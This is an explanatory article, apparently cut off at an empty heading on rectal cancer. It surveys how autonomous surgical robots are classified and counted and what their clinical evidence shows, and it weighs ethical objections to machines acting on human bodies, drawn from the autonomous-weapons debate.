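# Machine autonomy in actions that alter human bodies: the ethics, the evidence from robotic surgery, and where to draw the line

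## What counts as a machine acting on its own on a person's body?

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that positions or moves an instrument in a patient's body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first one for sale in 1993. It was an arm on the operating table that held the camera during keyhole surgery and moved it in response to a voice command or a pedal. Most surgical robots since then have also been under a surgeon's direct control. But a few machines now cut bone, remove prostate tissue or reshape the cornea by themselves after a doctor has approved a plan, and research groups are testing robots that learned surgical steps from recorded demonstrations. "Robotic surgery" can mean any of these arrangements, which is one source of confusion in the ethical, medical and legal debate over whether machines should act on people's bodies by themselves.

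Two operations show how widely surgical robots differ in autonomy. In a gall-bladder removal with Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, the surgeon sits at a console, views a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient and works the hand controls. Jointed arms at the bedside copy the movements with small instruments. The software can shrink each movement and filter out tremor, but the instruments stay still unless the surgeon moves them. In a knee or hip replacement with Think Surgical's TSolution One, planning software designs the operation around the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon reviews and approves the plan. The robot then mills the bone into shape while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) chose the same two machines in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* to illustrate the range among devices in current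 use.

### Four functions that can change hands

Engineers define autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks, on the basis of the machine's current state and what it senses, without human intervention. The definition appears in IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a document better known by its number, IEC TR 60601-4-1. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes safety standards for electrical devices; this document is guidance for manufacturers and binds nobody. It divides autonomy into four functions, and a designer can give each of them to the human, to the machine, or to both together:

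- **Generating** an option means working out a possible course of action, such as where to cut the thigh bone and at what angle.
- **Selecting** an option means settling on one of the courses available.
- **Executing** an option means carrying it out.
- **Monitoring** means collecting data on how the action is going.

With the da Vinci, the surgeon generates the plan, selects it, executes it and monitors the work. With the TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the machine executes it, and both surgeon and machine monitor the cutting. The TSolution One is therefore highly autonomous in executing the plan but hardly autonomous in selecting it, so anyone arguing about "autonomous surgery" has to specify which function they mean.

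The IEC working group found that many ordinary devices have some autonomy, although it had expected autonomy to distinguish medical robots from other equipment. One of its worked examples is the automated external defibrillator, which analyses a heart rhythm to determine whether the heart needs a shock. The group also cautioned that airlines often introduced automation to reduce risk, but investigators later found that it had contributed to fatal accidents.

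### Three kinds of machine

Surgical machines fall into three groups, depending on which functions the human performs and which the machine performs, and evidence about one group does not apply to the others.

A *surgeon-controlled* robot, also called teleoperated, reproduces the surgeon's hand movements and does nothing without them. The da Vinci is the standard case.

A *plan-executing* robot cuts, drills or ablates (destroys or removes) tissue by itself, following a plan that a clinician approved beforehand. Examples are the TSolution One and the lasers that reshape the cornea. The plan may come from the surgeon or from software, but it exists before the machine touches the patient, and the clinician who approves it can inspect it.

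A *learned policy* is a program, trained on demonstrations, that chooses the robot's next movements from camera images and sensor readings. The robot generates, selects and executes these movements itself, many times during a single stitch. A surgeon who starts such a robot approves a goal, such as closing a wound, whereas a surgeon who starts a milling robot approves the cut itself. These robots remain experimental, as do those that use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review published in August 2026, cites a survey that found most tests of reinforcement learning were in computer simulation or on tissue removed from the body, a few were on live pigs, and none were in humans.

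The boundary between plan-executing robots and learned policies resembles an older one between "automatic" and "autonomous" behaviour. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, describes an automatic system as predictable: it makes small corrections and fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous system copes with large changes by replanning its task, using explicit knowledge such as logical rules. A milling robot is automatic in this sense. A learned policy fits neither description well, because it can adjust to scenes that would defeat a fixed program but may contain no explicit, readable rules. The IEC document recommends dropping the word "automatic" when describing degrees of autonomy, because it confuses people, and using "autonomous" with care, because strictly it means full autonomy.

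### The six levels

Most writing on the subject describes a machine's autonomy with a single number instead of four functions. The scale comes from *Medical robotics*, a 2017 editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues. Car engineers already had defined levels for self-driving but medical robotics had none, and the editorial proposed six as "one possible framework". *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a review from July 2026, still organises the field by these levels.

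| Level (Yang scale) | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | The human has continuous control; the robot guides or restrains the movement | Mako, an arm for joint replacement |
| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task; the robot performs it | Dental robots that drill the jaw for an implant |
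| 3, conditional autonomy | The system generates strategies; the human selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that senses what its wearer wants to do |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None named; the analogy is a trainee surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | No human needed | None; "science fiction" in 2017 |

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for the patient, because that is where the operator stops controlling the movement continuously and instead starts it, watches and can intervene. Yang and colleagues illustrated Level 2 with a robot that sews a running suture along a line the surgeon has indicated. Dentistry now has commercial examples. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) describes Level 1 robots, where the dentist holds the drill and the arm keeps it on course,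 and Level 2 robots, where the arm drills the bone or places the implant according to the plan. Some of the Level 2 robots need the dentist to bring the arm into the mouth, while others move to the site on their own.

The table lists a prosthesis at Level 3 because that is the editorial's concrete example. The editorial also states that some devices and procedures had already reached this level, but it doesn't identify the surgical ones. Later writers have therefore largely used their own judgment about which surgical systems qualify.

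### How many robots sit at each level

Lee and colleagues made the only systematic count of surgical robots. They searched three FDA databases for devices the agency had ruled on since 2015, screened 37,981 records and identified 49 distinct robots. They classified each by its most autonomous capability, using Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), a scale they adapted from Yang's.

Forty-two of the 49 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3, with none higher. The Level 2 machines included the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, and a robot for steering instruments through the arteries of the heart. The Level 3 machines were the TSolution One, a prostate-biopsy robot and a machine that harvests hair follicles for transplants. The cleared devices with the most autonomy therefore work on bone, the prostate and the scalp, while surgeons still control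 the large soft-tissue operations of the abdomen and chest.

Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data in their submissions, largely because companies usually get approval by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which they can often do without testing on patients. Clinical data was more common for the more autonomous robots (all three at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2) than for those at Level 1 (13 of 42). These counts cover only data submitted for clearance, and independent groups may have run trials of the same robots later. Only two robots had machine learning in their FDA submissions, for tasks such as steering the camera, and three more had it only in their makers' advertising.

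One researcher screened the records and identified the distinct robots in them, partly from manufacturers' websites, so a second reader might reach a slightly different total. The total is also out of date, because the search ended in December 2023. The FDA cleared the da Vinci 5 in March 2024, according to The Robot Report. Alexander (2025) reported at the end of 2025, in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*, that it had since cleared systems from Medtronic and the British company CMR. In July 2026 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, a robot built into the operating table, for operations including appendectomy, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). Surgeons control all of these systems. A spine robot called Dynamis, for which LEM Surgical (2026) announced a second clearance in June,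 is harder to classify, because one arm steadies a vertebra while another carries out the intervention, and the company does not specify in its announcement how much of that the machine does unaided.

These additions enlarge the group at the bottom of the scale but do not show whether the group at the top has grown. There appears to be no newer count, since the August 2026 review of reinforcement learning still uses figures from Lee and colleagues. The FDA is paying more attention. In September 2026 it issued draft guidance for surgical robots and planned a two-day workshop on evaluating systems with autonomous or remote capabilities (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

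### Why the same machine gets different numbers

The dental paper, which applies Yang's scale, rates drilling or milling bone to an approved plan as Level 2, while Lee rates it as Level 3. In *Surgery 4.0*, the surgeons Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) rate it as Level 4, along with laser eye surgery. They regard the cardiac pacemaker as Level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

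The three verdicts differ because they rest on different criteria. Lee and colleagues ask chiefly who makes the plan, so their upper levels depend on the functions of generating and selecting. At Level 2, a robot carries out preprogrammed actions based on information from the surgeon. At Level 3, the system proposes a strategy for the particular patient, which the surgeon revises or approves. At Level 4, it would have to pick the best plan itself and adjust it during the operation. A milling robot whose software drafts the plan therefore reaches only Level 3. Gumbs and colleagues look at who moves the tool, so their upper levels depend on executing. They assign a high level to bone milling and laser eye surgery because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue, though they acknowledge that the autonomy is "programmed rather than learned".

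Laser eye surgery would probably drop to Level 2 under Lee's definitions, because the surgeon sets the parameters. Lee placed seven devices above Level 1, and none of them is a laser for eye surgery.

A planning-based scale can also give a higher level to a machine that does less to the body, which a patient would find odd. The AquaBeam, which cuts away tissue, is at Lee's Level 2. The biopsy robot is at Level 3 because its software proposes where to sample, yet the only physical action that Lee describes as automatic is positioning a needle guide and a needle stopper.

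At the bottom of the scale, the disagreement is only about numbering, but it can mislead. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at Level 0 because their output is the surgeon's intended motion. Lee reserves Level 0 for operations with no robot, so a da Vinci starts at Level 1. That is how Attanasio and colleagues could describe commercial surgical robotics as "solidly resting at Level-0" while Lee found 86 per cent of robots at Level 1, even though both were describing much the same machines. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) claim in *A human in the loop in surgery automation* that most surgical robots are at Level 3, which the difference in numbering doesn't explain. Their claim isn't based on a count, and Lee's count contradicts it.

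The FDA calls console-and-arms devices "robotically-assisted surgical devices", and its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* explains that such a device is "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". The reasoning goes back to the FDA's 2015 discussion paper *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices*, which noted that a standard definition of "robot" includes some autonomy and concluded that no robot on the market performed minimally invasive surgery autonomously. That conclusion was correct for keyhole surgery, but Lee and colleagues read the FDA's term as a claim that no cleared system has any autonomy. If the term does mean that, the TSolution One, which they say was first cleared in 2015, is a counterexample.

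Several authors have concluded that a single level of autonomy is not enough. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, add two scales from 1 to 5, one for the difficulty of the task and one for the difficulty of the surroundings. These distinguish a robot that moves rings between pegs on a training board from one that stitches a living bowel, even though the two might share a level of autonomy. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the software recommends, how far the work proceeds without input, and who holds authority over it. *The robotic PIANO* (2026) adds further items, including the conditions under which each automated function works, the ways it fails and the plan for handing control back. These proposals are sensible but take longer to write down than "Level 3", which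 may be why single levels are still used. A level is usable as long as the scale is given with it.

### Terms for reading the evidence

In a *randomised trial*, chance decides which patients get robotic surgery and which get the conventional operation. Without randomisation, surgeons may send healthier patients to one group, so a difference in results may reflect the patients rather than the method.

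Any trial has a limited number of patients, so its result comes with a *confidence interval*, a range of values compatible with the data. Researchers usually report a 95 per cent interval, calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Suppose 6 per cent of patients have complications with a robot and 5 per cent without, with about 450 patients in each group. The difference is one percentage point, but its interval runs from roughly minus two to plus four, so the robot might be slightly safer or noticeably worse.

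*Non-inferiority* means that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. For complications, the upper end of the interval must lie below that margin. The researchers in this invented trial could declare the robot non-inferior if they had set a margin of five points, but not if they had set one of three, so the choice of margin can decide the result. A finding of non-inferiority does not show that the robot is better.

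A *surrogate outcome* is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. The angle of a knee implant on an X-ray, for example, is a surrogate for pain and walking. It is much quicker to measure, but a straighter implant does not necessarily make the knee less painful. Short follow-up can also miss outcomes that matter to patients. The FDA cleared robotically-assisted devices for operations common in cancer patients, such as prostate removal, based on 30 days of follow-up, and it warns that the devices' effect on survival and cancer recurrence has not been established.

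*Conversion* means abandoning the robotic or planned method during an operation and finishing another way, usually by hand. Conversions matter for safety and for how results are calculated. If researchers drop converted patients from the robot's results, they remove the operations that went worst for the robot, so a sound trial counts every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned.

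## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to act on a person's body?

Some critics of autonomous machines hold that certain acts on a person require a human moral agent, meaning someone with a conscience who can weigh moral reasons, and that leaving such an act to a machine is wrong whatever the results. This is the per se objection (from the Latin for "in itself"). Even a sound trial showing that a machine injures fewer patients than a surgeon does would not answer it. Philosophers and lawyers developed the objection against autonomous weapons, which the US Department of Defense defined in 2012 as systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most of the literature is therefore about killing, and parts of it apply poorly to surgery.

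### The objection in numbered premises

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, sorts objections to autonomous weapons into two types. Some depend on the limits of the technology, such as difficulty telling soldiers from civilians, and better engineering could remove them. Others apply however capable the machine becomes. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* advises opponents of these weapons to lead with the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, because advances in technology are less likely to defeat it.

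Anderson and Waxman (2013), in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, who reject the per se objection, summarise it as the view that it is simply wrong to take the human moral agent "entirely out of the firing loop". Restated for any act on a body, the argument runs like this:

1. Some acts on a person are so grave that a moral agent must be the one who does them.
2. A moral agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them.
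3. No machine can do that, however accurate it becomes.
4. When a machine performs a grave act by itself, no moral agent does the act.
5. So it is wrong to let a machine perform a grave act by itself, even if a human would cause more harm.

Premise 3 also applies to surgery, since a program that lacks a conscience in war will lack one in the operating theatre. Premise 1 is plausible for surgery too, because opening someone's chest is about as grave as anything one person does to another short of killing. The problem is the word "does", which covers both deciding on an act and carrying it out. Critics of autonomous weapons have little need to separate the two, because such a weapon selects its target and fires within moments, whereas in surgery weeks may pass between the decision and the cut.

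Premise 4 is false for a surgeon-controlled robot, because the surgeon both makes the decisions and moves the instruments. A plan-executing robot makes a cut that a surgeon has decided on, so the objection applies only if premise 1 means that a moral agent must also produce the movement. That reading is hard to defend, because it would make it wrong to reshape a cornea with a laser, and it is unclear what a conscience would add to a milling path that a surgeon has already approved.

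Premise 4 is partly true for a learned policy. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, counts a weapon as autonomous only if some uncertainty remains about whom it will attack and why, even when it is working perfectly. A milling robot is not autonomous by that test, because a surgeon who has read the plan knows which bone it will remove. A robot that chooses each stitch from camera images does leave that kind of uncertainty, but only about the stitches, since a human decided that the wound needed closing.

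### Anderson and Waxman's forecast

Anderson and Waxman, two American law professors, concede that the objection is difficult to argue with, since it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not accept". They reply mainly by predicting that people will hand more and more life-and-death functions to machines, such as driverless cars or "automatic robot surgery technologies", because the machines prove safer, and that basic ideas about human and machine decisions will change along the way. They argue that a public that trusts self-driving cars will expect the same technology in weapons and might find it immoral to withhold it. *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars* (Anderson and Waxman, 2015) repeats the argument, cites aircraft landing systems as automation that people already accept, and concludes that the issue is largely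 whether, and how well, such systems work.

The prediction may well be right, but a change in attitudes would not show that the earlier critics were mistaken, because people can come to accept things that are wrong. Someone who holds premise 1 could accept the prediction and consider the change a moral decline.

On a more charitable reading, attitudes will change because people will have learned that machines do less harm. The argument then rests entirely on safety, and the objector has already denied that safety is decisive. Elsewhere in the essay, Anderson and Waxman do argue that it is. They write that the laws of war exist to protect civilians and reduce harm, and that human moral psychology is only a means to those ends, so a machine that achieves them more reliably is a good thing. This argument is stronger in medicine than in war, because patients go to a surgeon to get better, and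 the surgeon's virtue matters to them mostly because it makes that more likely. It still isn't a proof, because someone might reasonably want, for its own sake, to be operated on by a person who cares about them.

The safety claim was also a prediction when they made it, and they gave no surgical results to support it. "Automatic robot surgery" could mean a robot that executes a plan or one that follows a learned policy, so a good record for one would not show that the other is safe. If a machine does badly in trials, that is reason enough to keep it away from patients, without arguing that machine surgery is wrong in itself.

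Anderson and Waxman also ask at what point automation would become wrong. Automation arrives in small steps, and a machine may contribute more to a lethal decision than the human does long before it is fully autonomous. Anyone who wants a sharp boundary has to answer this, but cases on either side of a blurred boundary can still differ. In surgery, the objector can use the IEC's four functions to be more specific. The natural claim is that a human must do the selecting, even if a machine does the rest.

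### Can a machine have moral judgment?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for objections to autonomous weapons that no advance in engineering could remove. They also hoped to find some that would not condemn all autonomous technology.

One of the two arguments made by Purves and colleagues concerns rules. Danaher (2015) sets it out in *Should we stop killer robots*: a machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, that is, reducible to an exhaustive list of principles; it is not codifiable; so machines cannot exercise it. For the second premise, Purves and colleagues rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that general principles are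 part of moral judgment at all. To rule out a machine that works without codified principles, Purves and colleagues cite Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who held that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

Danaher finds both premises much less certain than the argument needs. He isn't sure the claim about morality is true, and he points out that machine learning offers a way round the claim about programming, because a program can infer its own principles from a large set of examples. Learned surgical policies already work without written rules for a good stitch, so surgical skill doesn't require such rules. Moral judgment is harder to learn this way, because recordings of instruments and tissue contain very little about why a surgeon thought an operation worth continuing. A policy could learn to sew from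 them without learning anything about when to stop operating. So the argument doesn't prove its conclusion for every possible machine, though the conclusion is probably true of robots that learn only from such recordings.

It is also unclear how much a machine's lack of moral judgment matters. Purves and colleagues distinguish three ways to go wrong: missing a relevant fact, judging the moral question badly, and carrying out a sound decision badly. In surgery, these might be mistaking one duct for another, continuing when the patient would have wanted to stop, and cutting too deep. They accept that a machine might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution. In an example Danaher invented, a soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 per cent of the time. Critics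 of the argument say it would be odd to prefer the soldier.

Sparrow objects to this kind of arithmetic in war. Sparrow argues that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three, so a machine should also be held to perfect compliance, unless only the number of deaths matters. This argument does not apply well to medicine, because most surgical injuries are accidents that happen even when people are careful, and patients accept some rate of complications in every operation for the sake of their own health. A sensible patient would therefore compare the two complication rates.

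### Acting for the right reasons

In their other argument, Purves and colleagues grant that a machine might do everything a good agent would do. In just war theory, the traditional thinking about when and how people may fight, a state must go to war for the right reason, not merely have one available. They extend this requirement to every life-and-death decision during the fighting. They argue that a machine cannot meet it, because acting for a reason requires seeing something as counting in favour of the act, and a machine has no such attitudes.

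Their main illustration is a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in harming people, but he doesn't see the harm as a reason against doing anything. He likes following orders, fights in a just war, spares civilians, uses no excessive force and kills scores of enemy soldiers. They argue that anyone troubled by sending him should be equally troubled by sending a machine. They also borrow a gentler example from two other philosophers. Giving Mary flowers is generous if the aim is to cheer her up and spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous, so the reason for an act is part of what makes it the kind of act it is.

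Purves and colleagues describe a strong reason against using autonomous weapons. It is always present, but other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Their version of the objection, one of the most carefully built, therefore supports a weaker claim than line 5 above.

Even so, the argument may rule out too much. Driverless cars also make decisions that can kill, and they act for no reasons either, yet many people look forward to them. Dombrovszki (2021) raises this objection in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Purves and colleagues had anticipated it and replied that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely face lethal choices, whereas weapons face them all the time. Dombrovszki answers that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so the comparison of frequency should count only accidental civilian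 deaths, which narrows the gap. He also asks how many lethal decisions would be too many, and argues that a weapon in a just war has a good purpose too, which is to protect the innocent and bring peace sooner. Purves and colleagues write that they would not be greatly concerned if their argument did rule out driverless cars, since any machine ought to meet a high standard before it makes grave moral decisions.

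Their two replies give different answers about surgery. A surgical robot has a peaceful purpose, like a car. But it works for the whole operation within reach of parts of the body where a mistake can kill the patient, so by frequency it is closer to a weapon. If frequency were what mattered, a robot sewing up a bowel would be more objectionable than a car on the motorway. That seems wrong, so purpose is the better reply, and it favours surgical robots.

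Surgery also probably doesn't require good motives from whoever performs it. A highly skilled surgeon might feel nothing for patients and work only for the fee, but a patient who needed the operation, agreed to it and had it done well has still received what the surgeon owed. We worry about such a surgeon because he might recommend unnecessary operations or work carelessly when he can get away with it. A robot has no financial motive, although its manufacturer and the hospital do.

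Dombrovszki also suggests that, because the commander carries the responsibility in an army, it may be enough that the commander gives the order for the right reason. A surgeon who approves a plan in order to relieve a patient's pain is in the same position. The surgeon has made the decision for the right reason, and the mill only has to follow it. This argument does not cover a choice that no human made.

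### The argument from dignity

Campaigners more often speak of dignity. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) collects several examples, including the claim by Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, that using unmanned systems to apply force in law enforcement is an affront to human dignity. The post does not itself endorse these claims, and Sharkey's survey, *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), lists it among the criticisms. According to the survey, Heyns argues that the machine's target becomes an object for destruction and cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity. He also argues that the people in whose name the machine kills lose out by giving up the chance to make a moral decision.

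Sparrow gives the idea a firmer basis by drawing on an essay on war by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel argues that whatever we do to someone intentionally must be aimed at him "as a subject", in a way that he could recognise as directed at him. Even enemies owe each other this, which is why soldiers must ask whether they may attack the person in their sights. When a machine picks the target, no human being asks that question or decides that this person should die.

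Sparrow then raises a difficulty for his own argument, which works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and whoever it kills, and the officer's ignorance of who that will be does not seem to rule out respect. Missile officers rarely know the names of the people at their target coordinates, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. But he sees a problem with treating the robot purely as a tool, because it looks less like one the more its advocates praise its ability to make complex decisions without human input. Where the robot is just a tool, he bases his case on convention. Societies differ on what counts as respect, for example in the treatment of corpses, and most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. He thinks this is enough to support a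 ban.

Critics have challenged the dignity argument. Sharkey supports a ban, but she concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique in offending dignity, that "dignity" has several meanings, and that campaigners should not rely on it alone. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, adds that the argument's supporters have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons share, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that more precise weapons might spare people a slow and degrading death, which would count in favour of using them. In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, an essay for the 2025 Berggruen prize, Haiden (2025) asks why a machine's decision should violate anyone's dignity, and frames the issue as violence by something without consciousness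 against someone who has it.

That framing suggests that surgery is a very different case, because the act is not violence in the ordinary sense. Kahn's difficulty is also greater in surgery, because "a machine without consciousness does something grave to a human body" describes a bone mill as well as a weapon. Anyone who thinks the mill is acceptable needs a narrower property to object to.

Surgery by a machine can pass Nagel's test. A patient under anaesthetic cannot appeal to anyone's humanity, whoever is operating, so the relationship Nagel has in mind has to exist beforehand, when a surgeon explains the operation and the patient agrees to it. If the machine then does what they agreed, the patient can recognise the act as directed at her. Sparrow's argument from convention would apply to surgery only if people felt the same revulsion at surgical robots as at killer robots, which surveys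 of patients could test.

### Four differences between surgery and weapons

Surgery differs from an attack in at least four ways: the patient consents, the operation is for the patient's benefit, a human has decided that it should happen, and injury is not the aim. A planned knee replacement has all four features, while an autonomous weapon has none, unless one counts a commander's general decision to release it. Comparing the two cannot show which feature matters, so cases that lack just one are more useful.

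| Case | Patient consents | Benefits the patient | A human decided on the act | Impairment is not the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned knee replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency surgery on an unconscious person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing a kidney from a living donor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vasectomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot that removes whatever it judges diseased | Yes, in advance | Yes | No | Yes |
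| Autonomous weapon | No | No | Only in general terms | No |

**Without consent.** Surgeons operate on unconscious accident victims, and few people object. Letting a machine carry out part of the surgeon's plan would not obviously change that. Automated external defibrillators already go further, since the machine itself assesses a person who has collapsed and cannot consent. Operating on a competent adult who has refused is a serious wrong, and equally wrong whether the surgeon uses a scalpel or a robot. The use of a machine raises a separate question of consent when a patient agrees to an operation by a human and gets one by a robot. That is wrong because someone overrode her choice, and it would be just as wrong if she had asked for the robot and got the human.

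A living donor gives up a healthy kidney and gains nothing medically. Her consent makes the operation permissible, and it is hard to see why using a robot that follows an approved plan would change that. Removing her kidney for a stranger while she is asleep, without her consent, would be monstrous with or without a robot. Consent and benefit to the patient can each make up for the absence of the other, up to a point, but an operation that lacks both is wrong whether or not a robot performs it.

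**Impairment as the aim.** A vasectomy is meant to stop a healthy part of the body from working. Because the patient wants this, it is not an injury in the morally relevant sense, and a machine could perform it without adding a new wrong. A weapon's aim is objectionable largely because the victim neither wants the result nor gains from it, so the difference in aim between weapons and surgery matters morally mostly because of consent and benefit. The difference also has some practical importance. A weapon that works perfectly kills people, while a surgical robot kills them only when something goes wrong, so making the surgical robot more reliable always helps the patient.

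The objection that it is wrong in itself for a machine to act on a person's body has some force when no human has decided on the act. Suppose a patient signs a form that allows a robot to explore her abdomen and remove anything it classifies as diseased. She has consented and the purpose is her health, but no person has judged that she should lose a particular stretch of bowel. A cardiac pacemaker also acts without a clinician's decision each time, yet few people object to it, because a doctor decided to implant it knowing that its actions would be small, predictable and of one kind. So a human has to have decided on the kind of act and on what is at stake in it, but not on every movement.

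With a remotely piloted drone, unlike an autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and fires. The victim still doesn't consent or benefit, and the aim is still to kill. Many people think such strikes are wrong, but not because a machine replaced the moral agent. So the human decision matters to whether a machine may cut into a person alone, while consent and benefit matter mainly to whether anyone may do it at all.

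A patient might try to supply the missing decision herself by agreeing to let the machine choose. Passengers in a driverless car do something similar, and Purves and colleagues think they give up little, because they still pick the destination and can take back control. An anaesthetised patient has chosen the goal of the operation but cannot take back control. Patients accept this with human surgeons too, but then they are leaving the decisions to someone who can understand what they would have wanted.

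Consent can also be too weak to justify letting a machine act on a person's body. Sparrow examines the claim that civilians in a war zone would rather face autonomous weapons than badly behaved soldiers. He regards such consent as coerced, since the army that offers the choice is also the threat. A patient who can choose only between a robot and an untreated disease is under pressure too, but the hospital did not cause the disease. The hospital's position is closer to the army's if it stopped offering surgery by human surgeons to save money and then cites patients' signed consent forms as proof that they prefer the machine.

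### What remains for choices made during an operation

The objection still applies where a machine has to make a choice that neither the surgeon nor the patient settled in advance. Most of the choices a learned policy makes are not of this kind. Whether to insert the needle a millimetre further left is a technical question that doesn't call for a conscience, because the right answer is whatever closes the wound best.

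Other choices set one of the patient's interests against another. A tumour in the salivary gland in front of the ear may turn out to surround the nerve that moves the face. Cutting the nerve makes it more likely that the cancer is gone, while sparing it preserves facial movement. A scan can't show which matters more to the patient. An actor might choose differently from a retired night watchman, or from another actor. The codifiability argument is most convincing for choices like this, because the answer depends on a particular person's life. It also matters here whether anyone is choosing for the patient's sake.

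For surgery, a version of the objection would therefore be that when an operation forces a trade-off between things the patient cares about, and nobody has settled it beforehand, she has a claim to a decision by someone who can understand what is at stake for her. Better results can outweigh that claim. A patient could reasonably accept a program that predicted patients' wishes more accurately than tired surgeons do. A surgeon who discussed the nerve with her the day before would also remove most of the problem. But her advance consent cannot cover a trade-off that nobody foresaw, and leaving that decision to a machine may also make it unclear who answers for the result.

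The same discretion includes choosing not to act. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack certain targets but seldom require it, so a soldier can hold fire out of mercy or doubt. According to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target turns that permission into an order. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, likewise oppose autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. Surgery has a mild equivalent. A surgeon permitted to remove tissue up to a certain boundary may stop short because the patient is doing badly or the tissue looks healthier than the scan suggested, whereas a machine programmed simply to complete the plan will continue to the boundary. The objection can therefore apply even to a robot that only executes a plan, if nobody can interrupt it.

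Sparrow thinks an autonomous weapon could not be relied on to stop and ask a human whenever it meets a moral choice, because recognising that a question is ethically difficult takes as much judgment as answering it. The same objection applies to a surgical robot. Anderson and Waxman suggest avoiding the problem with a cruder, hard rule, such as a ban on firing without human approval if any person is within a set distance of the target. A surgical robot could similarly be made to stop whenever it comes within a few millimetres of a nerve or finds anatomy that does not match the scan. It would then stop for many harmless reasons as well, and each stop would keep the patient under anaesthetic for longer.

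## Does the record of surgeon-controlled robots say anything about autonomy?

Claims that machines will operate more safely than surgeons need evidence from patients, but most of the statistics quoted for "robotic surgery" come from robots that a surgeon steers. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, put the number of da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025 at about 3.15 million. The manufacturer's announcement, Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026), gives "more than 3.1 million" for the year and more than 20 million patients to date. Intuitive (2026) also reported 11,106 installed systems at the end of 2025, which works out to roughly 300 operations per system that year.

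A few years ago, surgeons still did most keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments. Yee and colleagues cite a US sample of hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019 in which 24.2 per cent of minimally invasive abdominal operations were robotic. The share is probably higher now, since da Vinci procedures grew by 18 per cent in 2025.

News coverage makes it easy to mistake these operations for autonomous ones. In July 2026, engineers and surgeons in San Diego reported that humanoid robots had completed two operations on large non-primate mammals. The New York Sun ran the story as *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026), although the subheading said that human surgeons were controlling the robots remotely. UC San Diego's own account, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, also contradicts the headline's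 "Without Doctors Present", because in one of the operations, a gall-bladder removal, a human surgeon worked beside the robot as its assistant. In the other, two robots worked side by side, both under surgeons' control.

The San Diego robots weigh 60 pounds each, against about 1,800 for a typical surgical system, and the team hopes to send them to places that could never install the larger kind. But the team had to recalibrate them several times during surgery, and the operations took much longer than they do with existing systems. One of the senior researchers, who steered a robot himself, called it just as precise as a conventional surgical robot, but two operations are hardly enough to establish that.

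### Rectal cancer

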